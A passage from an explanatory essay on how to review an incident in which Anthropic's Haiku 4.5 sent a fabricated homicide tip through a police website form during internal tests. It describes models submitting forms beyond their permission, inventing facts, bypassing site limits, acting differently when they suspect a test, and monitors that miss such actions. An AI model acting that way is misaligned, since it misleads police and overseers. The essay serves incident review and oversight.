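Interviewers should ask what each person knew at the time. For example, what did the person who wrote the instructions expect the model to do on a page with a form? Why did the instructions list forbidden actions instead of permitted ones? Had anyone seen the model submit a form before?

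They should also ask what happened between September 28 and October 7. Staff may have spent those nine days confirming the facts or looking for other affected organizations.

The Lex Street team used interviewers who had done the interviewee's job in another city. People from rival AI developers would understand the work, but Anthropic might not trust them with its secrets. Former employees of AI companies or academic researchers would be easier for Anthropic to accept.

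Reviewers can also test whether the gap in the instructions was an ordinary mistake by asking ten engineers who have not heard of the incident to write instructions for the model for the same task. If eight of them also forget to restrict forms, the original author passes Hollway and Grunwald's substitution test, because competent colleagues made the same mistake. Anthropic should then change the template or the tools that all its engineers use. The exercise also protects the author from being judged in hindsight, because the other engineers do not know what went wrong.

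### Three kinds of cause and the records they require

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan sort the causes of an agent's errors into three categories. System factors stay the same wherever someone uses the agent, and include its training data and methods, its standing instructions (the system prompt), and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to the situation, and include the task, the tools available and the information the agent finds.

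Cognitive errors are observable failures in what the agent notices, understands, decides or does. They are closest to the harm in the chain of causes, but system and contextual factors lead to them. The term does not imply that an AI agent has a human-like mind.

The table applies these categories to the false tip and adds a fourth for organizational causes. Anthropic has confirmed that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms and that it chose the web pages at random. The other causes are hypotheses.

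| Category | Possible cause of the tip or the delay | Records needed to test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training rewarded the model for finishing a task even if it had to invent facts | Training records, system prompt, change logs, logs of the connecting software |
| Contextual factor | The task used random live pages and allowed forms | Task instructions, a saved copy of the police page, the browser's permissions and errors |
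| Cognitive error | The model did not treat a false witness statement as harmful | The model's written reasoning and actions, with times |
| Organizational cause | Nobody excluded police websites or checked the transcripts promptly | Approvals, monitoring schedules, staff messages, interviews |

The gap in the instructions was a system factor if it was in the system prompt, and a contextual factor if it was in the instructions for this one task. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* allows for overlap between these categories and advises investigators to choose the one that best helps them find a fix. The location matters here because a faulty system prompt could affect many other tasks.

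Reviewers can also divide the cognitive category into more specific errors. Haiku 4.5 filled in the form and sent it, so the error was not in carrying out the action. It may have failed to notice that the website was real or to understand that a false tip could mislead detectives, or it may have understood both and decided to send the tip anyway. Its written reasoning may indicate which of these happened, although Anthropic's earlier mistake is a reason to treat that reasoning only as a lead.

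### Causes inside the organization

The framework draws on a system that aviation investigators use to classify human error at four levels: organizational influences, unsafe supervision, conditions that make an unsafe act more likely, and the unsafe act itself. Ezell and his co-authors mention organizational practices as part of the chain of causes, but none of their three categories is devoted to management or supervision, the top two levels of the aviation system.

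Reviewers who looked only for those three kinds of cause could explain why Haiku 4.5 sent the tip but not why Anthropic took 72 days to find it. They should also ask who approved the use of random live pages, who could have excluded police websites, and who was supposed to read the transcripts. They should find out whether the team running these tasks heard about the July intrusions, and whether anything changed as a result.

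### Turning the substitution test into a measurement

To apply the substitution test to a detective, a reviewer has to judge what a competent colleague would have done. Reviewers of an AI incident can instead put another model in the same situation and count how often it makes the same error.

They would build an isolated copy of the police page and run Haiku 4.5 on it many times, changing one condition at a time. They would then run a different model with the original instructions. The results below are invented.

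| Model and instructions, 500 runs each | False tips | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, original instructions | 40 | 8% |
| Haiku 4.5, instructions that forbid submitting forms | 0 | 0% |
| A different model, original instructions | 35 | 7% |

The two models' rates differ by one percentage point. With 500 runs each, the margin of error on that difference is about three points, so chance could easily explain it. Replacing Haiku 4.5 would probably not solve the problem, because the other model makes the error about as often. If the other model had sent only one false tip, reviewers would have more reason to examine how Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5. At least one of the substitutes should come from another developer, since two Claude models may share a weakness.

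The new instructions produced no errors in 500 runs, but the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent. That figure comes from a common rule of thumb, which divides 3 by the number of runs to get an upper limit with 95 percent confidence. An agent that visited 10,000 similar pages could therefore send as many as 60 false tips. Blocking form submissions in the software would be safer than relying on the model to follow an instruction.

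The instruction's position matters too. In Anthropic's reruns, Mythos 5 stopped only about half the time when a reminder of its limits was one or two turns old. Reviewers should therefore place any new rule where it would appear in real use, and let each run continue as long as the original did.

### When the model suspects a test

The model may behave differently in a rerun if it recognizes the rerun as a test. This is a known problem with Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's published safety assessment of the model, which Willison quotes, covered scenarios meant to elicit blackmail and other extreme acts. Haiku 4.5 often wrote that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behavior in real situations and chose not to report them in full.

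The problem has continued with newer models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators used tools that read the model's internal state. In 43 percent of the transcripts, they found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made. The figure for Opus 5 was 32 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

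Models can behave worse when they suspect a test, so a rerun can overestimate the risk. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar real work.

The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seemed to matter more than knowing they were being tested. When Hsu and Arnesen told an agent only that it was in an evaluation, its performance did not change significantly. Telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

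Reviewers of the false tip could use the same method. They could tell some copies of Haiku 4.5 that the test measures how well they fill in forms, tell others that it measures safety, and tell the rest nothing. If the rate of false tips varied widely between the groups, the reviewers should publish the range instead of a single number. They should also check logs of Haiku 4.5's real work for forms that contained invented facts, since nobody staged those situations. Privacy rules may limit that search, but even a small sample would show whether Haiku 4.5 behaved very differently in the reruns than in real work.

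The original event may have involved the same kind of misunderstanding. Haiku 4.5 was performing "example tasks", so it may have treated the police form as part of an exercise. If reruns support this explanation, Anthropic should tell models plainly when a website is real. But this might not be enough, because evidence that a system was real did little to stop Mythos 5.

### One flaw in many copies

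A detective's bad habit affects that detective's cases, but every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so the same flaw can appear wherever people give it similar tasks. Reviewers should therefore search for every form that Haiku 4.5 submitted during this work, including those on sites whose owners never complained. Because Anthropic chose the pages at random, nobody could have predicted which organizations to warn, but the logs should record which sites the model visited.

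Customers also use Haiku 4.5 with their own instructions and tools, so restricting Anthropic's internal tests does not stop a customer's agent from sending false tips. If the reruns point to a flaw in training, Anthropic would need to warn customers, add a safeguard to the public product or retrain the model. A developer has an advantage over a police department here because it can change every future copy of the model at once.

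### Matching causes to corrective actions

Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's main fix was to cut live web access for internal evaluations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a narrower change, in which Anthropic switched off some live web features, limited others and added oversight. Reviewers would need to find out how much web access remains and whether the limits also cover internal work that Anthropic does not class as an evaluation.

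Cutting access is a strong corrective action, but it would not help Anthropic notice an error sooner in work that still needs the internet. Under the Lex Street team's rule that each reform must address a cause found in the case, the reviewers could consider these further actions:

- If the task needs live pages, the connecting software blocks every form unless a person has approved the site.
- If a practice environment fails to load, the run ends automatically.
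- If a model sends information to an outside website, a named employee gets an alert and checks it within a day.
- If Anthropic confirms that a model has contacted someone without permission, it sends them a short notice within two days and a fuller account later.
- The police find out why their website treated the tip as spam, and test whether a similar message would reach detectives.

A stricter filter might stop more false tips but discard a real witness's message, so the police should test for both effects. The reviewers should also ask whether detectives have a way to verify a tip's source before they act on it.

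### Publishing the findings and checking the repairs

Anthropic did not name the affected organizations, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so it gave less detail about each case. The police have already identified themselves, so a joint report on the tip could include more detail. It should include the model's instructions, the timeline, the rerun results and any causes the parties disagree about. It could leave out details of the spam filter that would help people evade it. If either side objects to a finding, it should publish its objection, as the Lex Street agencies could, instead of removing the finding.

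Six months later, someone outside the teams responsible for the repairs should compare three numbers with those from before the review: how many unapproved forms models submitted per 10,000 runs, how long Anthropic took to notice, and how long it then took to tell the people affected. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip and another nine days to tell the people affected.

A fall in the number of reported forms could mean that models submitted fewer or that the monitors missed more. To tell which, the outside checker could secretly send forms from test runs to a dummy website and record how many the monitors caught. If the monitors caught only half, Anthropic would need to fix its monitoring before it could claim that the other repairs had worked.
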